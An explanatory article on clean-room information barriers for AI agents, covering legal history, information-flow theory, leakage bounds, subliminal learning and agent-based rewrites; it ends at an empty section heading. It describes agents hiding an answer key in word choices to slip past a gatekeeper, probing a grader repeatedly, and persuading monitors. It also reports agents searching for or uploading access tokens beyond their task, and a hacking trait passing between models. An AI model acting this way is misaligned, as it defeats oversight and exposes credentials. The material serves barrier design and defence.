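# Clean-room information barriers in AI agent systems

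## What a clean room is, and what changes when the workers are AI agents

In a clean room, people build something from an approved description of a protected original, without access to the original itself. The method became well known in the early 1980s, when American companies wanted to sell machines that ran the same programs as the IBM Personal Computer but could not lawfully copy IBM's code. A clean room is one kind of information barrier, which is any arrangement meant to keep particular information from a particular party. Developers can build such barriers into systems of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by running commands, reading files and calling other software. Much of the method carries over to agents, and parts of it get easier. But its central promise, that the builder has never seen the original, is much harder to make about a model trained on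 a large share of the public internet.

### How a clean room works

The method splits the job between a reader and a writer. The reader studies the original program and writes a specification, a document stating what the new program must do. A gatekeeper, often a lawyer, checks the specification for anything that belongs to the original's owner. The writer, who has never seen the original, then writes the new code from the specification alone. Everyone keeps a written record of who saw what, and when.

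The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide from an American legal research institute, fills in the procedure. Its subject is trade secrets, but the steps are much the same for copyright. The readers form a "dirty team" and the writers a "clean team". If the gatekeeper finds protected material in the specification, the dirty team reworks it, as many times as it takes. The writers' questions also go through the gatekeeper, and so do the answers. A stricter option obliges the readers to tie every requirement in the specification to public information or to know-how that the company had already documented. At the end the gatekeeper may inspect the finished product as well. (The guide's own word for the gatekeeper is "Monitor", which means something else in AI.)

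The participants sign a written protocol that sets all this down. It lists each team's members and the dates they joined or left, and it has to describe the protected information well enough for people to recognise it without giving it away. Choosing the gatekeeper raises a similar difficulty. The Sedona Conference observes that an outsider is independent but may not know the technology well enough to spot a secret in a specification. An insider would spot it, but may be biased towards the company or look biased to a court. Any gatekeeper, including a program, has to know roughly what the secret looks like.

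### Phoenix and the IBM BIOS

The best-known clean room produced a BIOS, the built-in program that starts a personal computer and gives other software a standard way to use the hardware. Makers of IBM-compatible machines needed one that behaved exactly like IBM's. IBM had printed the full code, about 8 kilobytes, in a technical manual, and some companies copied it. In August 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright can protect a BIOS. IBM's legal action forced Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and others to rewrite their BIOSes.

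Phoenix Technologies, then a small Massachusetts software company, had engineers read the IBM listing and write a specification of the interface, covering the call points, interrupt vectors and character tables. Phoenix gave the specification to a programmer (some accounts say several) who had worked on a Texas Instruments chip, had never written code for the Intel processors in IBM's machine, and had not read IBM's manual. It kept a log of the exchanges between the two sides. Phoenix released the new BIOS in May 1984 and charged computer makers $290,000 for a licence. To reassure them, it took out a $2 million insurance policy against copyright suits.

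Phoenix set no legal precedent, but it showed that computer makers and an insurer would rely on records showing that the programmers had not read IBM's code. That code was published, so the barrier had to control who had read it. This is far harder when the writer is a model trained on published text.

### Why it works against copyright and not against patents

Copyright forbids copying, and two people who independently write the same thing have not copied each other. Brock (1989), in *Current Cases*, writes that an owner claiming infringement must show a valid copyright, access to the work by the accused party, and substantial similarity between the two works. A clean room is a defense on access, but an incomplete one. A companion note to Brock's, on a dispute over karate video games, explains that in rare cases the similarity is so striking that a court may infer copying without any proof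 of access. Long identical passages are therefore a problem for a clean-room writer even with records showing no access to the original.

The method also depends on the distinction between ideas and their expression. Copyright covers only the expression, a rule that Gray (1989), the federal judge who decided *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, calls an axiom. The American statute leaves procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation unprotected, so a specification can lawfully carry them across the barrier. Under the doctrine of "merger", which Gray also describes, copying the expression is lawful too when it is inseparable from the idea, because protecting it would let the owner monopolize the idea without meeting the conditions of patent law.

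A patent covers the invention itself, so someone who reinvents it without knowing it exists still infringes. A clean room doesn't prevent this, because the specification gives the writer a way of doing something, which is the kind of thing a patent can protect.

### NEC v. Intel

A clean room was used differently in the case that Gray decided. NEC, a Japanese electronics company, sold two processors, the V20 and V30, that ran the same instructions as Intel's 8086 and 8088. The dispute was over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a chip that control which transistors switch for each operation. NEC sued in December 1984 for a declaration that it had not infringed, and Intel counterclaimed.

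NEC admitted that it had access to Intel's microcode under a licence, so it could not claim ignorance of the code. It argued instead that the hardware left so little choice that any competent engineer would have written much the same code. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions. Such errors are hard to explain by NEC's argument, because hardware constraints rarely force an engineer to make a mistake.

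The court therefore heard about a third version of the microcode, written from scratch by an engineer who had the appropriate hardware but no access to either company's microcode. Tech Monitor reported as the hearings closed that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Gray ruled for NEC on 7 February 1989. By Brock's account, the judge thought the clean-room version was "compelling evidence" that the similarities between NEC's and Intel's microcode came from constraints. Those similarities were greatest in the shortest routines, where an engineer has the least choice, and one sequence was identical in the NEC and clean-room versions. Gray held that the short routines were protected, if at all, only against virtually identical copying.

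The clean room was a control experiment and played no part in making NEC's chips. It showed how similar two programs turn out when nobody copies, which gave the court a basis for comparison. NEC would have won without it, because Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright. Nearly three million copies of the microcode, about 10.6% of the total, had gone out without the required copyright notice. Intel still claimed the larger victory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*, because the ruling confirmed that copyright can cover microcode. NEC already held a patent licence from Intel.

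### Preventing copying and proving it did not happen

Phoenix's arrangement kept IBM's code out of the new BIOS and produced a record that a customer or a judge could check. NEC's arrangement only produced such a record, and did so after the chips already existed.

A clean room can fail to keep protected information out even when outsiders do the work. The Sedona Conference cites a 2014 appeals decision involving UPI Semiconductor, in which the accused company had hired outside firms to draw up new layouts and schematics. The court did not accept this as a clean room because there was evidence of contamination, meaning that a party meant to be ignorant of protected information had it. A clean room can also keep the information out but leave the writer unable to prove it. The law does not require a clean room, however. In 2000 the software company Connectix won an appeal against Sony even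 though its engineers had disassembled Sony's BIOS directly, after trying and failing to wall off its teams from each other.

The distinction matters for AI agents because their barriers often do one job well and the other poorly. A developer may have a complete transcript of what an agent read in a session and still not know what it absorbed in training.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights and its context. Training sets the weights, usually billions of numbers, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model receives in one session: instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output, and whatever its tools return.

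A model cannot open a file itself, so ordinary software called the harness does it. The model writes a request, say to list a folder or run a test. The harness carries out the request with one of the tools it offers, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer. Each call depends only on the weights and the context, so an agent's apparent memory is text that the harness has kept and supplied again. The commands usually run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with its own files and often little or no network access.

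Larger systems add more models. An agent can start a subagent to do part of its task, usually with a fresh context that contains only the parent agent's instructions. A monitor is a model or program that examines an agent's actions and can flag or block them, and a grader is one that scores the agent's work.

A clean-room rewrite fits this structure easily enough. One agent gets the original source code and writes the specification, which a person or a program checks. The harness then starts another agent in a sandbox that contains only the specification.

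### Where a secret can sit

The "nothing else" requirement is the hard part because a model can get a secret from its context, environment or weights, and each needs its own kind of barrier.

The context is the easiest to control because the harness determines what goes into it and can save every character. A saved record of the context is more complete than anything Phoenix had, since no log of meetings and memos captures everything a person read or overheard.

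The environment is everything the agent's tools can reach, including files in the sandbox, old versions in a project's history, downloadable packages, the web, and notes left by another agent. A secret there has not yet reached the model, but a single command may fetch it. Companies that run clean rooms with people rely heavily on instructions and signed assurances. A sandbox can make it impossible for an agent to reach the secret, provided that whoever set it up blocked every route. The routes people miss are mostly unintended channels, which carry information although nobody created them for that purpose, such as a cache that two agents share.

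An agent can also use a file without reading it. For example, a command can copy a protected file into the finished product, or run the new program against a hidden answer key and report only "pass" or "fail". The protected text never appears in the context, and the transcript shows just the command, so searching transcripts for protected text will miss this.

The weights hold whatever the model learned before the session began. The harness cannot filter them, and nobody can yet fully list what they contain, though models can sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. In its one paragraph on AI, the Sedona Conference suggests that AI tools might lower the risk of contamination by people, assuming nobody trained the tools on the protected information. That assumption may well hold for a trade secret that has stayed secret, but it is probably false for a program whose source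 code has been on the internet for years.

Secrets also move from one place to another. An agent that saves a summary of what it has read moves a secret from its context into the environment, where the next agent may find it. A company that trains its next model on old transcripts moves their contents into the weights.

### A human writer and a model compared

Phoenix dealt with contamination by choosing someone who had not read the original. The Sedona Conference suggests questionnaires about each candidate's work history and, where the company can afford it, an entirely new team. No procedure can make an engineer forget the original, so a company that cannot do without an engineer who has read it has to rely on safeguards, such as auditing the engineer's contributions or limiting the role to giving broad guidance and approving or rejecting the final product.

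A new session retains nothing from the previous one if the harness carries no notes across, so the same model can serve as reader in one session and writer in another, which no person could do. But every session runs on the same weights. If the original was in the training data, every session of every copy of the model begins with that exposure, and replacing one copy with another does not help. The equivalent of bringing in a new team would be using a model trained on different data, which few developers could commission. Asking the model about prior exposure does not help much either, because it cannot reliably report what its training data contained. The dispute over an AI-assisted rewrite of chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text, is partly about exposure through training data.

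Human programmers also remember other people's code from years of work, and a clean room does not count this general experience as contamination. In the Sedona Conference's questionnaire, experience with industry-standard technology counts in a candidate's favour, and only experience with the competitor's technology is a reason for exclusion. A developer usually cannot separate the two in a model's training the way an interviewer can in a person's career.

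The kind of evidence that helped NEC has the same problem. A developer could easily repeat that experiment with a model, running it a hundred times from the specification to see how similar the programs are. But the 1989 result was informative because the third engineer had not seen Intel's code. If the model was trained on the original, a close match could come from the constraints of the task or from the training, and the experiment would not show which.

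### Four uses beyond rewriting

Copyright is only one reason to keep information from an agent. In an evaluation, which tests what a model can do, the protected material is the answers, and the model being tested is in the writer's position. The answers may have been in its training data, in a file it can open, or in the prompt.

Designers have to decide what a monitor or grader should see. A monitor that reads an agent's own justification of its actions has more information to judge them by, but the agent may also persuade it to accept actions it should flag. A grader that can tell which model wrote an answer may favour one model's answers.

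Passwords, access keys and private records pose a different problem because the agent often has to use them without revealing them. The model's weights hardly matter here, because a password issued yesterday isn't in any training data. The risk comes from what is in the agent's context and environment. Preventing a leak matters more than being able to prove later whether one occurred, because a thief can use a stolen key long before anyone reads the log.

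Developers also run several agents or subagents on the same problem in parallel, hoping to get independent attempts. Agreement among five agents is good evidence only if none of them could read another's notes. Even then, copies of the same model may make the same mistake because they have the same weights.

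## Deciding what may cross the barrier and how much it can reveal

A usable barrier policy specifies what is secret, from whom, for how long, and what kind of agent might give it away. It also specifies what may cross the barrier, because a clean room can't produce anything if nothing crosses. An instruction such as "Keep the agent away from the answers" leaves most of these decisions open.

### What is secret, from whom and for how long

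Suppose a company tests a model on a multiple-choice exam with 40 questions. The secret is the answer key and anything someone could use to work it out, such as worked solutions or the program that generated the questions. It must be kept from the model under test and any agent whose notes that model can read, but the grader has to see it. In a software rewrite, the source code is secret, but the program's behaviour mostly isn't, because the new program has to reproduce that behaviour.

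The period matters because a secret can stay valuable after the session that used it ends. A password is worth stealing until someone changes it, and an exam key is worth stealing for as long as anyone uses the exam, which may cover several generations of models. If the grader's transcripts quote the key, the company has to keep them out of its training data for that whole time.

### Four kinds of agent to guard against

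Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of how the company screens its coding agent's actions, gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. A mistaken agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A manipulated agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). A misaligned agent pursues a goal of its own.

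Overeager agents are a particular problem for barriers because they can leak information without meaning to. In one incident Anthropic describes, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, searched configuration files for other access tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A clean-room writer could easily do something similar when the specification is incomplete, since the quickest way to fill the gap is to look up the original.

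How strict the gatekeeper has to be also depends on the kind of agent. Mistaken and overeager agents don't disguise what they pass on, so a gatekeeper who looks for recognisable pieces of the secret has a fair chance of finding them. Manipulated and misaligned agents may well disguise it, so the gatekeeper has to assume that each of their messages carries as much of the secret as its form allows. A policy that permits free text between a mistaken reader and its writer may be much too loose if the reader is manipulated or misaligned.

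### Noninterference

The strictest policy allows no information to cross. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this idea exactly in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference. The earlier Bell–LaPadula model, then the standard account of military computer security, describes mechanisms that stop illegal flows of information but doesn't define what the absence of such a flow means (Purdue University, *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, lecture slides).

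The definition treats a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Now delete from w every command that came from a group of users G, and call what remains w−G. The group G does not interfere with another group H if

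out(w, u) = out(w−G, u)

for every possible sequence w and every user u in H. The members of H see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing.

For a barrier around a secret, the useful version is about data. Run the system twice, changing the secret and keeping everything else the same, and the writer must see the same thing both times. (Developers can also use this comparison as a test.)

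Noninterference is stricter than access control. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that one group can create, change or delete. If those commands do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start, that user will always be told that it does not exist, even after the group creates it. Many sandboxes fail this test because they return "permission denied" for a file that exists and "no such file" for one that doesn't, so an agent can learn that a file exists without reading it.

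### A clean room as controlled declassification

Any useful specification breaks noninterference. If someone replaces the original with a program that behaves differently, the reader has to write a different specification, and the writer sees the difference. A specification that stayed the same whatever the reader had studied would satisfy noninterference, but it would give the writer no information about the original. A login screen also breaks noninterference, because changing the password changes which word the screen accepts. *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (Smith, 2011) treats small leaks as unavoidable in practical systems.

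A clean room is a case of declassification, a deliberate decision to let some protected information through. Phoenix let the interface of IBM's BIOS through and held back the code, a distinction copyright law had mostly made already. A developer who hides exam answers from a model has no such law to rely on and must write rules for which facts may cross, in what form, with whose approval, and how much may cross in total.

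Noninterference is still the right standard for everything outside the rule. If two different originals would lead to the same approved specification, the writer should not be able to tell which one the reader had. If the writer can tell, information must be getting through by some other route, perhaps a file name or an error message. The definition also allows for a gatekeeper. Goguen and Meseguer note that interference need not be transitive, so a policy can let the reader affect the gatekeeper and the gatekeeper affect the writer while forbidding the reader from affecting the writer directly.

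### Lampson's confinement problem

Access rules don't stop a party that is allowed to see a secret, such as the reader in a clean room, from passing it on. Lampson (1973) describes the same problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program sending that data to the program's owner. The customer can complain about wrong results, but will generally see no sign of a leak.

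Lampson sorts the ways a program can leak information into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage includes any file that the program can write and its owner can later read. The note's example of a legitimate channel is the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive and whose amount could encode data. A covert channel is one not intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs for everyone else.

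A program can leak information through whether a file is open, as well as through the file's contents. On some systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another has it open for reading. A confined program that can only read files can therefore signal one bit at a time by opening and closing them, while a second program keeps checking whether they are in use. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Modern agent sandboxes, with their package caches and shared build tools, are much more complex than that.

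The note's remedies apply quite directly to agents. A confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, which a harness can arrange by starting each session with an empty context. Anything the program calls must itself be trusted or confined. For a reader agent, that includes its subagents and its search tool, because a web search sends the query to another company. For channels that must stay open, Lampson proposes "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices so that the program cannot influence the amount.

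Masking everything can take a lot of resources. Lampson suggests that customers who can accept some leakage instead limit how much a channel can carry, which takes fewer. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", though eliminating it is much harder. A gatekeeper can likewise restrict a specification by fixing its form in advance and letting the reader fill in only the fields.

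### The Brewer–Nash rule

A policy must also define what a party may look at after it has seen something confidential. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule from the financial industry, where an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. It groups competing companies into classes. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files the analyst has already opened, or to a class in which the analyst has opened nothing. For example, an analyst who has read only Oil Company A's files may then read a bank's files but not Oil Company B's.

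What someone has already read limits what they may read next, and a fixed list of clearances cannot express this. Brewer and Nash imagine a manager who wants to give a sick colleague's files to another analyst. The firm needs a record of what the second analyst has already opened to know whether that is safe. A harness can keep that record for every session. If the original program and the new one belong to the same class, the harness will block any session that has opened the original from starting work on the new one.

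A second rule deals with indirect leaks. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies something from Oil Company A into the bank's folder, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore let people write to a company's folder only if they cannot read any other company's confidential data. In an agent system, the shared folder might be a notes file or a bug tracker. "Sanitized" information, which disguises the company's identity, may flow anywhere, and so may an approved specification.

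To apply the rule to agents, we have to decide what counts as one analyst. Brewer and Nash apply it to the human user, not to each program the user runs, since otherwise anyone could open two competitors' files through two programs. For agents, memory is the better test. Two sessions that share a notes file count as one analyst, while a fresh session with no notes counts as a new one, provided the secret was not in the model's training data. This makes the rule easier to follow than it was for a bank, which needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group of competing clients.

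### A bound on what a message can reveal

Limiting the form of a message limits how much it can reveal because it reduces the number of different messages that can be sent. A message with at most 2ᵏ possible values carries at most k bits, which means that it multiplies the chance of guessing the secret by at most 2ᵏ.

Suppose the writer's best single guess before the message arrives is right with probability V. For each possible message, consider the writer's best guess after seeing it. Before any message arrives, that guess is right with probability at most V, so the chance that the message arrives and the guess is right is also at most V. There are 2ᵏ possible messages, so the writer's total chance of guessing right after seeing the message is at most 2ᵏ × V.

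Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), study the general case, in which the same secret can lead to different messages at random. They measure a leak by the chance of guessing the secret correctly after seeing the message, divided by the chance before. The largest possible ratio is the sum of each message's highest probability under any secret. Each of these probabilities is at most 1, so the ratio is at most the number of messages.

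The bound holds regardless of what the writer already knew or whether the reader is honest, so it is suitable for manipulated and misaligned agents. But the count of possible messages has to include everything the writer can observe. If the writer can also tell whether the message took one minute or two to arrive, the count doubles and the bound rises by one bit.

### The bound applied to an answer key

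An exam of 40 questions with four options each has 4⁴⁰ possible keys, which is 2⁸⁰, so the key holds 80 bits of information. Suppose an agent has seen the key and has to send the model under test information about the exam, such as its topics and difficulty. The table compares a free-text note, a form with 12 fields of eight options each, and a grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" but can be used 80 times.

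| What crosses | Possible messages | Bits | Chance of guessing the whole key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 2⁻⁸⁰, about 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Form with 12 fields of 8 options | 2³⁶, about 69 billion | 36 | at most 2⁻⁴⁴, about 1 in 18 trillion |
| Pass/fail verdict, 80 times | up to 2⁸⁰ | up to 80 | no useful limit |
| One page of free text | far more than 2⁸⁰ | thousands | no useful limit |

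The bound is useless for free text. A 2,000-character note written in a 64-character alphabet has 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but even a sensible note has 2⁸⁰ versions if it has 80 places where either of two words would fit. An agent could hide the key across these word choices, and a gatekeeper would see an ordinary note.

The form can leak enough answers to spoil the exam, even though the table correctly bounds the chance of recovering the whole key at 1 in 18 trillion. Each answer is worth two bits, so 36 bits can spell out 18 of the 40 answers. A model that knew those and guessed the rest would expect 23.5 correct answers, compared with 10 by guessing alone, and a more efficient code would raise the score further.

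Alvim and colleagues show the same problem with a system that stores a 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals one user's password at random. The chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which hardly matters. The chance of naming at least one user's password correctly rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to certainty. Both count as 10-bit leaks because both chances grow by the same ratio, so the paper also measures the difference between the chances before and after the leak. A policy should therefore state which loss counts. For an exam, that is the number of extra correct answers. To keep that number low, the form has to be much smaller. Three fields with four options each carry 6 bits, enough to reveal the answers to three four-option questions.

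How much the repeated verdict reveals depends on what the agent may submit. If it must submit a complete answer sheet and passes only when all 40 answers are right, 80 attempts have just 81 possible outcomes, since the first pass comes on one of the 80 attempts or not at all. The verdicts then reveal at most a little over 6 bits, and the key is still safe. If the agent may submit a single answer, it can try the options one by one. This takes 2.25 attempts per question on average, so 80 verdicts determine about 35 of the 40 answers. If it may ask whether the answer is one of two options, two verdicts determine each answer and 80 determine the whole key. A grader that returns the number of correct answers reveals up to 5.4 bits each time, so 15 such scores could in principle be enough to determine the key.

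A gatekeeper that explains its rejections is also a grader of this kind. An agent that can revise and resubmit a rejected message learns a little about the rule each time, and may end up with a version that passes and still carries the secret. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that guards agents against planted text and prevents such retries. Its planner, the model that decides which tools to use, writes one complete plan before any tool runs. Ordinary software checks the plan, and if the plan fails, the task ends. The planner never receives the verdict, so it cannot keep adjusting the plan until it passes. This also means that an honest planner cannot correct a mistake. Most clean rooms need some back and forth, but they can set a fixed number of rounds and count the total bits across all of them.

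### Inference from indirect evidence

Most specifications have to be free text, where the bound doesn't help, so the gatekeeper has to judge the content. The usual check is whether the text states anything secret, but a text that passes can still let the writer work the secret out. The classic models leave this problem aside. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude it. Brewer and Nash note that disguising a company's data works only if there is enough data to stop people from inferring whose it is, and then assume this is possible.

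Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a language model can infer a fact from evidence scattered across its training data. They fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on statements that gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The models could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, with none of the distances in context and without writing out any reasoning. A gatekeeper reading any one of the training statements would not have found the city's name in it. In a similar experiment, models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could state the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

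A clean-room writer has an easier task than those models did. It has the whole specification in its context, it can reason at length, and it can often run code to test a guess. The gatekeeper therefore has to judge everything the writer has received, including the answers to earlier questions, together.

No gatekeeper can rule out inference completely, because what someone can infer depends on what they already know. Alvim and colleagues discuss the best-known attempt, the statistician Tore Dalenius's rule that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not have learned without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful database can meet this standard, since some prior knowledge could always turn a harmless answer into a revealing one. Language models have a great deal of prior knowledge. But Alvim and colleagues prove that a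 message's capacity also limits what it reveals about any other, correlated secret. A 6-bit form reveals at most 6 bits about anything, including secrets the gatekeeper never thought of.

### Subliminal learning

Inferring a secret requires evidence that bears on it, but a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted number, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

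The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10,000 lists per teacher. With wolves as the animal, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in their best run with Qwen's default instructions. The share reached 97.9% when they trained and tested the student with a short instruction saying it was ChatGPT.

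Traits more worrying than a favourite animal can also pass. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a chess game that a model can win only by hacking it. Students fine-tuned on 100,000 lists of numbers from this teacher tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers that did not cheat. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name.

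Their experiment most relevant to a barrier is the one closest to passing on a secret. The researchers created a small neural network with random settings, so that nothing about it could have been in any model's training data, and trained a teacher model to predict its outputs from 50,000 examples. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, from which the researchers removed all digits and every word related to the task. The predictions of a student model trained on this material explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for the best straight-line formula fitted to the real data.

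This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which contain far more information than the words themselves. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the text alone, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were worthless. But text alone did strengthen a skill the student already partly had. After training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, one student counted letters correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%.

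Filters fail here, as a gatekeeper does with free text, because they control what the data is about but still allow an enormous number of possible datasets. Even 10,000 lists of one three-digit number each could carry about 100,000 bits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The order of these numbers had no pattern for a filter to find, yet the lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small models from Pythia, an open family built for research. In another family, OLMo, they kept 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so which part of the data carries the signal seems to vary by model.

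### When the subliminal effect disappears

Subliminal learning is fragile, and developers can control some of the conditions it needs. The clearest is training, which changed the student's weights in all these experiments. A writer that only reads a specification in its context, with its weights fixed, does not meet that condition.

The type of training matters too. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at medium ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 19.9% when the instructions called it ChatGPT and in 12.9% with no instructions. But full fine-tuning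 is not a reliable protection, because Tang and colleagues got a transfer with it in a small Pythia model.

Some traits do not pass from teacher to student at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute this transfer to a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour towards a trait. The instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and training on the teacher's output builds a similar vector into the student. When adding the vector directly did not change the model's preferences, as with raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the preference did not pass to students either. This account doesn't cover every case, since Dubiński and colleagues could not match their best letter-counting student with any single vector they tried.

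Whether the teacher and student are the same model matters most for a clean room. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, which Blank and colleagues attribute to models representing the same concept differently. Tang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly and found that using a different model weakens the effect but does not remove it. They counted a student as affected only if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. With the same Pythia model as teacher and student, 97% of runs passed this test, and preference for the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points in those runs. With models that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed and the typical rise was under one point, although the largest was 61. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers,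 the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Results on subliminal learning from one kind of model may not hold for another. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that training only the first language layer did not reproduce the effect in a model that handles both images and text. Earlier work on text-only models had suggested that training this layer might be enough.

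None of these experiments showed the transfer of a stored text such as a password or an answer key, and a single specification is much smaller than the training sets they used. The risk arises when a company fine-tunes its next writer on the output of models that have read the original, which is easy to do by accident with old transcripts. The Brewer–Nash rule requires a record of who has read what, and that record should cover training data as well as files. The company should keep the output of any model that has read the original out of the writer's training set, even after a filter has removed every mention of the original. Where that is impractical, training on plain text instead of probabilities and choosing a writer from a different model family should reduce what gets through.

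## Running a clean-room rewrite with AI agents

Once a developer has decided what may cross the barrier, the rewrite takes six steps. A reader session gathers the facts, and a gatekeeper checks the specification. The developer shuts down the reader session and starts a writer in an empty workspace with no network access. Someone independent compares the finished program with the original, and the developer logs the whole process. Two projects from early 2026 serve as examples here because their developers described what they did in unusual detail. One is an emulator of an old processor, and the other is chardet, the Python library at the centre of a licensing dispute.

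### The choices at each step

The reader can study the original's source code, or work only from documentation and the program's behaviour. Source code gives a fuller specification, because programs do many things that nobody documented, but documentation and behaviour give the reader much less protected text to leak. Brandon Thomas, a software developer, says he took the second approach for his open-source replacements of seven Adobe applications. In *Recreating Adobe*, the legal scholar Guadamuz (2026) reports that Thomas worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and drew on published documents such as Adobe's specification of the PSD image format. Guadamuz adds that nobody yet knows whether the claimed clean-room process would stand up to scrutiny.

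Working without the source code can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening*, a November 2026 post about such clones, describes REA, a tool that lets an agent inspect a compiled program, explain how a feature works and build its own version. An agent with such a tool may decompile the program, which reconstructs something like the source code from the file that customers receive. An agent that does this needs a gatekeeper as much as one that reads the source. Some agents may also refuse the task. The same post quotes reports from around the end of October that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had started blocking reverse-engineering tasks.

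The specification should probably leave out the original's internal design. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, always giving it the interface and some of the tests. For some rebuilds, the agent also got a statement of what the library was for. For others, it got that statement plus requirements and an architecture document, which a language model had recovered from the original. The extra documents made no significant difference to the share of hidden tests that the new libraries passed (33.7% against 35.8%), but they made the division into modules more like the original's, raising similarity from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That similarity is an improvement in ordinary software work but a legal risk in a clean room, because American courts can treat a program's structure as protected expression.

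The gatekeeper can be a person, a program or another model, with or without access to the original. A gatekeeper with access can find copied passages by comparing the specification with the original, but a model that has the original in its context may reproduce parts of it when editing the specification. A gatekeeper without access has to rely on general rules and a list of forbidden names.

The reader session can leave material behind after it closes. Coding tools usually save each session so that the user can resume it, and the reader may have downloaded files. Deleting everything is the surest way to keep it from the writer, but the transcript is also the best record of what the reader saw, so it makes more sense to move the transcript somewhere the writer cannot reach.

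The writer needs an empty workspace and no network access, and the sandbox should enforce both. Without a network, the writer can't install packages or look things up, so the developer has to supply the packages and reference documents beforehand. The writer also needs a way to test its program. Running the original on the same machine is convenient but risky, since installing a Python library usually puts its readable source on the disk. The developer can instead run the original on another machine and pass across only inputs and outputs, which count towards the total information that crosses the barrier.

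Splitting the work may even improve the result. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds programs by reading their documentation and probing the compiled version. Earlier systems let one agent switch freely between probing and coding. *SpecFirst* gives the probing to a specification agent, which finishes before a second agent starts to code. With this split, the coding agent began writing earlier and produced larger, more complete programs. The system was meant to produce better software and had no secret to protect, so a developer might want to split the work even when a clean room isn't needed.

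The log is most useful if the developer keeps it as the work happens. Reed Smith, an international law firm, advises this because the records may have to support a defence of independent creation. The firm leaves open whether agents can fill both roles, even when instructions keep the original from the writer.

### The Z80 emulator

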